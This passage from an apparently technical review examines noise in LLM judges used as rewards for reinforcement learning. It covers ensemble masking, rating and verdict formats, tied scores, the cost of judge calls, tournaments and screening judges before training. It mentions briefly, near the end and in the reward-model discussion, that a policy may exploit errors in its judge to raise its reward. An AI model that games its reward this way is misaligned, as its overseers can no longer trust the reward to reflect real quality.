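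One physiology question had two essential criteria: naming the hormone motilin and mentioning a related process in the gut. The response named motilin but left out the process. GPT-4o-mini's expected rating was 4.00 and DeepSeek's was 2.63. The disagreement was 0.34, so the mask removed the response.

Another response argued that doctors could override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, although an essential criterion required the opposite conclusion. GPT-4o-mini gave it an expected rating of 4.99, and DeepSeek gave it 1.96. GPT-4o-mini had put nearly all its probability on 5, so its confidence weight was close to 1. Weighting by confidence can't correct a judge that is confidently wrong, but the mask at least keeps the disputed score out of the update.

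With the mask, the score of the Gemini and DeepSeek pair rose from 0.307 to 0.347, and that of the DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini pair from 0.330 to 0.364.

The disagreements were mostly systematic. In four further runs, which paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the mask removed about 25% of 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.61% of those. If two equally strict judges had disagreed at random, each would have given the higher rating about half the time. The mask therefore mainly removed responses that GPT-4o-mini rated far more leniently than DeepSeek did, which is a difference in stable error. Liu and colleagues point out that the mask can also remove useful warnings, when one judge correctly catches a safety problem that the other misses.

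### How reliable the ensemble gains are

The best ensemble included GPT-4o-mini, which was also the grader. When GLM-5.3-Flash did the regrading, the ensemble still led DeepSeek alone by 0.023, which suggests that this overlap does not explain the result. But the masked Gemini and DeepSeek pair, which had appeared to beat every individual judge, fell behind DeepSeek alone in the regrading.

A bigger concern is variation between training runs. The HealthBench results appear to come from one run per setting. Their 95% confidence intervals, about 0.010 either way, cover the choice of test prompts but not the luck of a particular run. The results for different mask thresholds suggest that this luck matters:

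| Threshold | Responses masked, Gemini and DeepSeek | Score, Gemini and DeepSeek | Score, DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0% | 0.314 | 0.331 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 | 0.337 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 | 0.365 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 | 0.235 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 | – |

The two score columns use different subsets of HealthBench. For the first pair, masking 2% of responses lowered the score by 0.041, while masking 5% raised it by 0.016. There is no obvious reason for masking more responses to reverse the effect, but differences of several hundredths between otherwise similar runs would explain it. If so, picking the best threshold partly means picking the luckiest run. For the second pair, Liu and colleagues chose the threshold on half of the test prompts and confirmed the score on the other half. This guards against a lucky set of prompts but not a lucky training run, because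 both halves tested the same trained policy.

Other comparisons are equally erratic. When the team weighted each judge by its highest single probability instead of its variance, the score on the shorter test fell from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained policy's score. In the invented example, the same change would raise the reward only from 0.746 to 0.765. Small changes in reward can matter under GRPO, but such a large drop is probably partly due to chance.

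The same doubt applies to the comparison most relevant to judge noise. With the mask in place, whole-number ratings from DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini trained a policy that scored 0.295, compared with 0.364 for the confidence-weighted expected ratings. The gap may not come only from removing sampling noise, because switching to expected ratings also added the confidence weights, broke ties and changed which responses the mask removed. The 0.295 is also surprisingly low. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied whole-number rewards and both judges were used only for the mask, the policy scored 0.342, barely above the 0.339 for GPT-4o-mini without a mask.

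Liu and colleagues repeated their science runs with five random seeds. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice test, the best ensemble averaged 0.412 and the best single judge averaged 0.406, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Ratings, verdicts and critiques

Zhang and colleagues kept the judge model fixed and changed its output format. They trained two small policies, each with two judges, and used GPT-OSS-120B to grade them on two medical and two scientific tests, which gives 16 comparisons per change of format. They reported the standard deviation over repeated runs. To measure repeatability, they called the judge five times on the same response and criterion and averaged the agreement over the ten pairs of calls.

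In the standard format, the judge wrote a critique and then answered true or false, with one criterion per call. The next table compares the other formats with this one. The third column gives the average of the 16 score differences, and the last column counts how many of them exceed the sum of the two standard deviations.

| Format | Repeatability | Average change in policy score | Clear differences |
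|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 | Higher in 7 of 8 settings | +0.007 | 4 better, 1 worse |
| Verdict without a critique | Highest of the three critique formats | +0.003 | 1 better, 1 worse |
| Verdict first, then critique | Lower than for the verdict alone | +0.009 | 5 better, 1 worse |
| All criteria in one call | Lower in 7 of 8 settings | −0.008 | 6 worse |

Ratings produced the higher mean score in 10 of the 16 comparisons. If the format made no difference and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 23% chance of ratings scoring higher in at least 10. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons.

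The repeatability figures for ratings and verdicts are hard to compare because a verdict that changes from true to false counts as complete disagreement, while a rating that changes from 8 to 7 counts as 90% agreement. This is a reasonable way to measure noise in the reward, but a judge can score well on it by giving every response nearly the same rating.

Policies trained with a judge that gave its verdict before a critique scored 0.006 higher on average than those trained with a verdict alone, even though the verdict alone was the most repeatable format. Only two of the 16 differences were clear. Noise in the judge's scores probably doesn't explain the gap, because a critique written after the verdict can't influence it, so both formats avoid the variation that comes from sampling a critique first. The gap could come from the wording of the judge prompt or from chance.

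Putting the verdict before the critique helped mainly with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The average gain was 0.018 with this judge and less than 0.001 with GPT-OSS-20B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. If so, the gain comes from better verdicts as well as steadier ones. The advantage was also less consistent with a larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where putting the verdict first raised scores slightly on three tests but lowered the score on the fourth from 0.533 to 0.498.

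Judging all criteria in one call is the clearest case where scores became less repeatable and policies got worse. But accuracy also fell in seven of eight settings, ties became more common, and the weaker judge marked more criteria as met, especially those early in the list.

### When tied scores help

Zhang and colleagues explain the advantage of ratings partly by ties, which are rarer with ratings than with true-or-false verdicts.

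*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) reports a pilot that fits this explanation. The reward was a teacher model's judgment of each response, expressed in one of four forms, including a probability, its logarithm and a yes-or-no verdict. The logarithm gave the largest average gain in accuracy on mathematics and coding, 13.3 percentage points, and the yes-or-no verdict gave the smallest. Each form had only one run. Ties can't explain the whole pattern, because the probability and its logarithm rank responses identically and differ only in the spacing between scores.

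But more ties don't always mean a worse policy. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3-1.7B's medical responses without writing critiques, 69.4% of the response pairs in a group were tied, and 38.8% of groups had eight identical rewards. When it wrote a critique first, the figures were 34.8% and 6.2%. The trained policies scored almost the same, 0.262 and 0.261 on HealthBench and 0.323 and 0.321 on the other medical test.

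A tie harms training only when it hides a real difference between responses. If the responses are about equally good, breaking the tie with noise would only give them false advantages. Ties may have hidden real differences when Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct judged Qwen3-1.7B's science responses on all criteria at once. Ties rose from 26.3% to 63.6%, and the policy's scores on the two science tests fell by 0.011 and 0.022.

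Some teams deliberately ignore small score differences. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) studies trained reward models that give different scores to equally good responses. Its method runs the model with random parts of the network switched off to estimate how uncertain the scores are, then uses the results to sort responses into groups with the same reward. Policies trained on these coarser rewards were better and exploited errors in the reward less. The *Thomson* report describes a similar step in training on pairs of better and worse responses. The developers dropped pairs whose factuality scores differed by less than 0.10 because judge variability made the order doubtful.

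### Steadier rewards that trained worse policies

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of getting a verdict from the same judge model. In one, the judge writes whether the response meets a criterion. In the other, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) estimates the probability that it does. The probe involves no random sampling, so its score for a given response is essentially fixed.

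The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on science questions with each judge and had GPT-4o grade the results. The table also gives each judge's agreement with GPT-4o on fixed responses, measured by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to criteria that a response meets and those it doesn't.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
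| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdict, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The untrained policy scored 0.232. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe had no sampling noise and agreed with GPT-4o far more often than the written verdicts did, but using it as the reward produced a worse policy. The setup even favoured the probes, since they were trained on GPT-4o's labels and GPT-4o was also the grader.

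Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave extreme scores to too many of the policy's responses, which left little variation within a group. This would be another case of a judge with little noise and little signal. The best policy came from the 1.7-billion-parameter probe, so training can go well without sampling noise, but removing the noise doesn't guarantee that it will. The table gives only one trained policy per judge, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

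Zheng and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking to write group travel plans, using four reward formats. They measured how well the resulting plans served the group and how much each format's scores varied when only the presentation of a plan changed. The variances below are for medium- and high-quality plans with eight travellers.

| Reward format | Variance across presentations | Group utility after training |
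|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 1.57 | 6.50 |
| Rubric with fixed weights | 0.82 | 6.31 |
| Checklist of yes-or-no items | 2.22 | 6.28 |
| Separate score for each traveller, fixed weights | 0.75 | 7.07 |

Before this training, the policy scored 6.17. The rubric's scores varied about half as much as the overall score, but training on the rubric produced a slightly worse policy. The rubric measured general qualities of a plan rather than how satisfied each traveller would be. The separate scores were steady and did measure satisfaction, but that method also checked facts with tools, so steadiness alone may not explain its success. All the variance in the table came from presentation, so repeated calls would not have reduced it.

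### What a direct test would require

Teams often reduce judge noise without testing whether the policy improves as a result. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), for example, describes running the judge at low temperature to make its scores steadier, but does not compare this with using a higher temperature or averaging scores over several calls.

*JURY-RL* (2026) comes closer to varying the amount of checking. In its mathematics runs, a proof checker tests the answers that appear most often among the policy's samples. Runs that tested one, two or three candidates all ended at about 72% accuracy. But the extra checks went to different answers, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of scoring the same response several times.

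A direct test would keep the judge, its prompt, its temperature and the number of training steps the same, and compare using one judge score per response with using the mean of, say, eight. It should use the mean because a majority vote can change the expected reward as well as the noise. The judge's scores should vary between calls, for example because it writes a critique before scoring, so that averaging has noise to reduce. Scoring the policy at several points during training would show whether noise slows learning or lowers the policy's final performance.

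Such a test would also need repeated runs. In the comparison of ratings and verdicts by Zhang and colleagues, the median standard deviation between runs was 0.006. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.010 at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs per setting would have to be about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.006 ÷ 0.010)² = 5.6,

or six. If the standard deviation were 0.020, which the erratic HealthBench results make plausible, the same calculation gives 63.

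## What extra judge calls cost, and how training teams spend them

Scoring every response eight times makes the judging bill up to eight times as large. The extra money could instead buy more responses, a stronger judge or a longer run, so extra calls are worthwhile only if they help training more than those alternatives.

### A second call or another response

Let g be the cost of generating one response and training on it, and c the cost of one judge call. With m calls per response, a budget of B pays for B ÷ (g + m × c) responses. S is again the standard deviation of the expected scores within a group, and N is the standard deviation of the noise in a single score. Averaging m calls gives the rewards a variance of S² + N² ÷ m. The random error in the update also falls as the number of responses rises, so

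variance of the update = constant × (S² + N² ÷ m) × (g + m × c) ÷ B.

After multiplying out the brackets, only two terms depend on m: S² × c × m, which grows with every extra call, and N² × g ÷ m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

m = (N ÷ S) × √(g ÷ c).

Suppose N equals S and a response costs four times as much as a judge call. The formula gives two calls. With S, N and c all set to 1, the product of the two brackets is 2 × 5 = 10 for one call and 1.5 × 6 = 9 for two, so the second call lowers the variance by only 10%. If a response costs the same as a judge call, the product is 2 × 2 = 4 for one call and 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 for two, so one call is best and the rest of the budget is better spent on more responses.

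In general, a second call is worthwhile when g ÷ c is greater than 2 × (S ÷ N)². The last column of the table uses the signal share of 0.23 estimated earlier from Yagubyan's scores, which makes N about 1.8 times S.

| Cost of a response ÷ cost of a call | Best number of calls when N = S | Best number of calls for the noisier judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 (variance 7% lower than with one call) |
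| 4 | 2 (10% lower) | 4 (32% lower) |
| 16 | 4 (26% lower) | 7 (54% lower) |

The formula is approximate. It treats the update as an average over independent responses, although GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It assumes the noise is equally large for every response and independent between calls. It counts repeated calls at full price, although some providers charge less for input they have recently processed. It also leaves out stable errors, which more calls or responses would not remove.

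Extra responses also give the policy more chances to produce a rare good answer, a benefit the formula leaves out. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta trained models to detect content that breaks the company's rules. On one task, performance rose from 0.17 with groups of 8 responses to 0.65 with groups of 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128. On another, it rose from 0.53 with 8 responses to 0.63 with 32 and then levelled off. They note that the judge's capacity limits group size in practice, especially when it has to check several criteria for each response. Larger groups therefore leave less capacity for scoring each response more than once.

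### The judge's share of time and compute

The most detailed account of judging in production training comes from Chen and colleagues, who built the Thomson models at Thomson Reuters with Imperial College London. They set aside 32 GPUs for judging throughout reinforcement learning, for both a large and a small policy.

| Policy and stage | Other GPUs | Judge GPUs | Judge's share |
|---|---|---|---|
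| Large, stage 1 | 208 | 32 | 13% |
| Large, stage 2 | 224 | 32 | 13% |
| Small, stage 1 | 96 | 32 | 25% |
| Small, stage 2 | 176 | 32 | 15% |

Over both stages, judging took about 13% of the GPU-hours for the large policy and 22% for the small one. Judging takes a larger share with a smaller policy because generating responses takes less compute but judging them does not.

In these runs, the rest of the work took three to seven times as much compute as judging. If the noise had been as large as the signal, scoring every response twice would have lowered the variance of the update by about 6% to 16% for the same total compute. This assumes that the judge's GPUs were fully busy and that every reward came from a judge, although some of the Thomson rewards came from exact checks.

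In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with GPT-5.5 as the judge, making a separate call for each rubric criterion. A training step on medical questions had 256 responses and needed about 7,700 judge calls, or 30 per response. The median step took 2,274 seconds, including 1,451 for judging and 460 for generating the responses.

If time is the main constraint, scoring everything twice in this setup would be worthwhile only if N were more than about 2.2 times S. That is unlikely because the judge was so consistent. When Yazdani and colleagues asked it for each verdict three times, an average of 1.27% of the verdicts differed from the majority. That share equals the average noise variance of a single verdict, so a reward based on 30 equally weighted criteria would have noise with a standard deviation of √(0.0127 ÷ 30), or about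 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scoring twice would then be worthwhile only if the expected scores within a group had a standard deviation below about 0.01.

Much of the judging time was probably spent waiting. The software sent only eight requests at once, and each reply was about six tokens long. Sending more requests at once would shorten the wait, but only up to the provider's limits, which blocked 739 attempts during one measured step.

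Extra judging can increase compute use more than it increases training time. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), adding a judge increased training time from 8.8 to 11.7 hours, or 33%. The judge also needed a fifth GPU, so total compute rose from 35.2 to 58.5 GPU-hours, or 66%. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes a method that trains a rubric writer alongside the policy and makes four times as many judge calls as a simpler method. Training took only 78% longer, partly because many calls ran at the same time.

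Waiting for the judge or other outside services can also leave the training hardware idle. *RubricEM* (2026), which trained a research agent, began with 32 GPUs and cut the number to 16 after a week because API calls, including those to the judge, limited the speed of the run. *SeekJudge* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, reports that most of the training overhead was time spent waiting for the judge, so it starts judging while the agent is still working. Chen and colleagues run generation, judging and training in parallel, so some updates use responses from a policy up to five versions old.

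Published compute totals may leave out the judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports 1,415 hours on eight-GPU machines, but this covers only training the policy.

### Cheaper calls

Many teams try to spend less on each score, for example by checking several criteria in one call so that the judge reads a long response only once. The training judge in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* checks three criteria per call and returns only the verdicts, while the reference judge checks one criterion at a time and explains its answer. *RubricEM* estimates that scoring all criteria together costs 60% to 70% less than an earlier system's separate calls.

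Zhang and colleagues found that judging all of a rubric's criteria in one call produced noisier scores and weaker policies. Chen and colleagues therefore test different numbers of criteria per call before training and avoid those that make the grading too ambiguous.

Teams can also save compute by using smaller judges. In *DecomposeRL* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, replacing a judge of 32 billion parameters with eight specialised models of 0.4 billion each cut a training run from 240 to 48 GPU-hours. Average accuracy on the main tests fell from 86.3% to 85.8%, and accuracy on each of two other benchmarks fell by about one point. Training the small judges took another 24 GPU-hours, but a team has to do that only once.

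Xie and colleagues got similar savings from a probe that reads a model's internal activity instead of having it write a verdict. By the time they compared the policies trained with the two rewards, the 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote verdicts had used 24.98 hours of judging time, and the 1.7-billion-parameter probe had used 2.33. The labels for training the probe cost about $2.43. The probe also produced the better policy.

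Lyngkhoi and colleagues recommend keeping large judges out of the training loop. They argue that calling a hosted judge for every response adds a lot of waiting for little extra signal, and they offer a small text classifier instead. They don't report measurements to support this view.

A team can also leave some criteria unjudged. Yazdani and colleagues treat a rubric like an exam, in which some questions are harder than others and some better separate strong candidates from weak ones. A small network predicts both properties from the text of each criterion. The system first judges the criterion that should reveal most about the current group of responses, updates its estimate of each response's quality, and then chooses the next criterion.

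Judging only half of the criteria cut the number of calls by 49% and shortened the median step by 24% to 29%. The trained policies met about as many criteria as policies trained by ordinary GRPO with the full rubric (73.4%). The method scored 74.6% with the full rubric, so skipping half of the criteria lowered its score by about one percentage point. Choosing half of the criteria at random lowered ordinary GRPO's score by 2.3 points. Each result comes from a single training run.

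### Tournaments

Comparing responses with each other usually takes more calls than scoring them separately. A group of eight needs eight calls if the judge scores each response once, but 28 if it compares every pair. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports.

In the version with pairs, the software shuffles the eight reports and divides them into four pairs. The judge uses a rubric to pick the winner of each pair, which receives one point and goes on to the next round. The judge then compares the four winners in two pairs and the last two reports in a final, so a tournament takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 calls. The software can then reshuffle the reports and run another tournament. It adds up each report's points, rescales the totals to between 0 and 1, and adds a separate reward for correct formatting.

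Even a perfect judge would give noisy rewards after one tournament, because the scores depend on the pairings. If the second-best report meets the best one in the first round, it gets no points, the same score as the worst report. Repeating the tournament averages over both the random pairings and the judge's noise.

With three tournaments, the judge made 21 calls per prompt, compared with 28 for all pairs, and training took 67.77 hours instead of 88.59. After one pass through the training data, the policy trained with three tournaments scored 52.3, compared with 46.3 for the policy trained on all pairs. After a second pass, the all-pairs policy scored higher, at 50.6 compared with 47.8.

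The number of calls was a poor guide to training time. Runs that scored each report separately used eight calls per prompt and took 11.48 hours on average, while a single tournament used seven calls and took 59.65 hours. Longer inputs may explain part of the difference, because the judge has to read two long reports for each comparison. Later rounds also have to wait for earlier ones, but this can't be the whole explanation, since comparing all pairs has no rounds and took longest.

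These runs are also among the few that vary how much judging each group receives. In the version with groups of four, the judge picks two winners from each group, so a tournament takes only three calls. The next table lists the policies' overall scores.

| Tournaments | Pairs: calls | First pass | Second pass | Fours: calls | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 | 3 | 48.8 | 53.1 |
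| 2 | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 6 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 | 9 | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 12 | 49.9 | 50.3 |
| 8 | 56 | 47.0 | 53.8 | 24 | 41.2 | 55.1 |

The scores don't rise steadily down each column as judge calls increase. Eight tournaments beat one after the second pass in both versions, by 3.6 and 2.0 points. But three tournaments did worse than two by 5.2 and 7.6 points, and there is no obvious reason why a third should hurt. Each setting had only one training run, so chance could explain much of the pattern. The training judge and the final grader were also the same model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

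### Giving more calls to uncertain responses

Making the same number of calls for every response wastes calls if the judge scores most responses consistently and a few erratically. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) divides a fixed number of calls among responses to minimize the largest error in any response's average score.

If the noise variance of each response is known, their method, ROBIN, always gives the next call to the response with the largest value of

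noise variance ÷ number of calls so far.

The number of calls each response receives ends up proportional to its noise variance. In practice a team doesn't know these variances, so a second version, ROBIN-HOOD, estimates them along the way:

1. Call the judge the same number of times on every response.
2. Estimate each response's noise variance from its scores, and raise the estimate to allow for the small number of calls.
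3. Give the next call to the response whose raised estimate, divided by its number of calls, is largest.
4. Update that response's estimate and repeat step 3 until the budget runs out. Then average each response's scores.

For K responses and B calls, the proof for ROBIN shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, no average is wrong by more than

√(2 × (sum of the noise variances) × ln(2K ÷ δ) ÷ B).

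If every response gets the same number of judge calls, the same argument gives a bound that replaces the sum of the noise variances with K times the largest one. ROBIN therefore helps most when a few responses are much noisier than the rest. The guarantee concerns only how far scores are from the judge's own expected score, so it doesn't cover errors the judge makes consistently.

ROBIN-HOOD has a guarantee of the same form with a larger constant, but the guarantee requires 16 × ln(4KB ÷ δ) calls per response in step 1. The experiments had 1,000 responses, a budget of 100,000 calls and a δ of 0.007, so step 1 would need nearly 400 calls per response, or nearly four times the whole budget in total. Saha and colleagues used about 20 calls per response instead, so the evidence for the method is its measured results, not the guarantee.

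Those results are based on 30 ratings of each response from each of two small judges, on four qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Further judge calls were simulated by drawing from the stored ratings. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness ratings, the largest error after 50,000 calls was 0.413 points with equal allocation and 0.265 with ROBIN-HOOD. With equal allocation, it was still 0.291 after 100,000 calls.

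Saha and colleagues conclude that their method, ROBIN-HOOD, needs about half as many calls as equal allocation. This is roughly right on average. Across the eight combinations of judge and quality, ROBIN-HOOD with 50,000 calls had a smaller error than equal allocation with 100,000 in four cases. In the other four, its error was up to 22% larger.

A training loop would need a different version of the method. The first obstacle is that the method makes 20 judge calls per response before any adaptation begins. The policy writes new responses at every step, so the judge would have to make those calls again each time, and even four calls per response would be too many for most training runs.

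The goal is different too. A policy update adds up the errors of many responses, so their total matters more than the largest one. Suppose a team has 24 calls for four responses, three with a noise variance of 1 and one with a noise variance of 9:

| Calls proportional to | Calls for the four responses | Largest remaining variance | Total remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal allocation) | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1.50 | 2.0 |
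| Noise variance (ROBIN) | 2, 2, 2, 18 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Noise standard deviation | 4, 4, 4, 12 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

ROBIN cuts the largest variance to a third but leaves the total unchanged. The total stays the same for any set of noise variances, because equal allocation and ROBIN both give K × (sum of the noise variances) ÷ B. The total is smallest when the number of calls is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise.

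Deciding on calls one at a time also slows training, because each decision has to wait for the previous score. Stopping early can also bias the rewards. Suppose a team calls an accept-or-reject judge twice, adds a third call only if the verdicts differ, and uses the fraction of accepting calls as the reward. A response that the judge accepts on 90% of calls then gets an average reward of 0.924 instead of 0.9, and one that it accepts on 10% of calls gets 0.076 instead of 0.1. More calls per response would not remove this bias if the stopping rule stayed the same.

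A team can avoid both problems by deciding how many calls to make before it sees any scores. For example, it could measure the noise for each kind of prompt in advance and make more calls for the noisier kinds. Saha and colleagues suggest a similar extension, which would predict the noise from features such as the question's complexity and the answer's length.

### Screening judges before training

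Chen and colleagues score each response once per reward during training. One score can take several judge calls, for example to list a report's claims and then check them against its sources. Before training, they use repeated scoring to find out which judge designs are too noisy.

The test uses a fixed set of prompts with several responses each, and the judge scores every response several times under identical settings. The signal-to-noise ratio then comes from three steps:

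1. Compute the variance of the repeated scores for each response, and average it over all responses. This is the noise variance.
2. Pick one of the repeated scores at random for each response, as if the judge had scored it only once. Compute the variance of these single scores within each group and average it over all possible picks and all groups.
3. Divide the result of step 2 by the noise variance, subtract one and take the square root.

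Here is an invented example with one prompt, three responses and two scores for each:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Variance of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 6 | 7 | 2 |
| B | 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 4, 2 | 3 | 2 |

The noise variance is (2 + 0 + 2) ÷ 3 = 1.33. There are eight ways to pick one score per response, and the variance of the three picked scores averages 4.67 across them. The ratio is therefore √(4.67 ÷ 1.33 − 1) = √2.5, or about 1.6.

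The subtraction is necessary because the variance of single scores includes noise as well as signal, so dividing S² + N² by N² gives S² ÷ N² + 1. Without it, a judge that scored at random would appear to have a ratio of 1, as if its signal were as strong as its noise, when its ratio should be zero on average. On a small sample, the quantity under the square root can be negative, which a team would treat as no detectable signal.

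This ratio is the S ÷ N in the formula for the best number of calls. With a ratio of 1.6 and responses that cost four times as much as a judge call, the formula gives 1.3 calls, and comparing whole numbers of calls confirms that one is best. A team that has screened its judge can therefore also work out whether averaging several calls is worth the money.

Screening takes far fewer judge calls than averaging throughout training. Scoring eight responses to each of 100 prompts, with eight scores per response, takes 6,400 calls. In a training run with 500 steps and 256 responses per step, scoring each response once more would add 128,000 calls.

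Chen and colleagues used the ratio to compare judge models, judge prompts, levels of reasoning and numbers of criteria per call. They found it "empirically predictive of whether a reward subsequently improved during reinforcement learning". This is useful evidence, but a rising reward doesn't prove that the responses got better, because the policy may be exploiting an error in the judge.

The screening also influenced how they spent their judging budget. They use small judges for simple checks and move to stronger models only when changing the prompt and rubric doesn't make the scores reliable enough. They reserve full reasoning for the hardest judgments. For several rewards, they replaced one overall score with four to six criteria, each rated from 1 to 7, because a judge that weighs several qualities at once may weigh them differently on each call.

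They warn that a high ratio doesn't show that a judge is right. To check whether its scores match real differences in quality, they compare the scores with the preferences of legal and other subject experts. Experts can't review every change to a judge, so the team first uses the ratio to reject judges whose scores are mostly noise. They don't try to make the ratio as high as possible.
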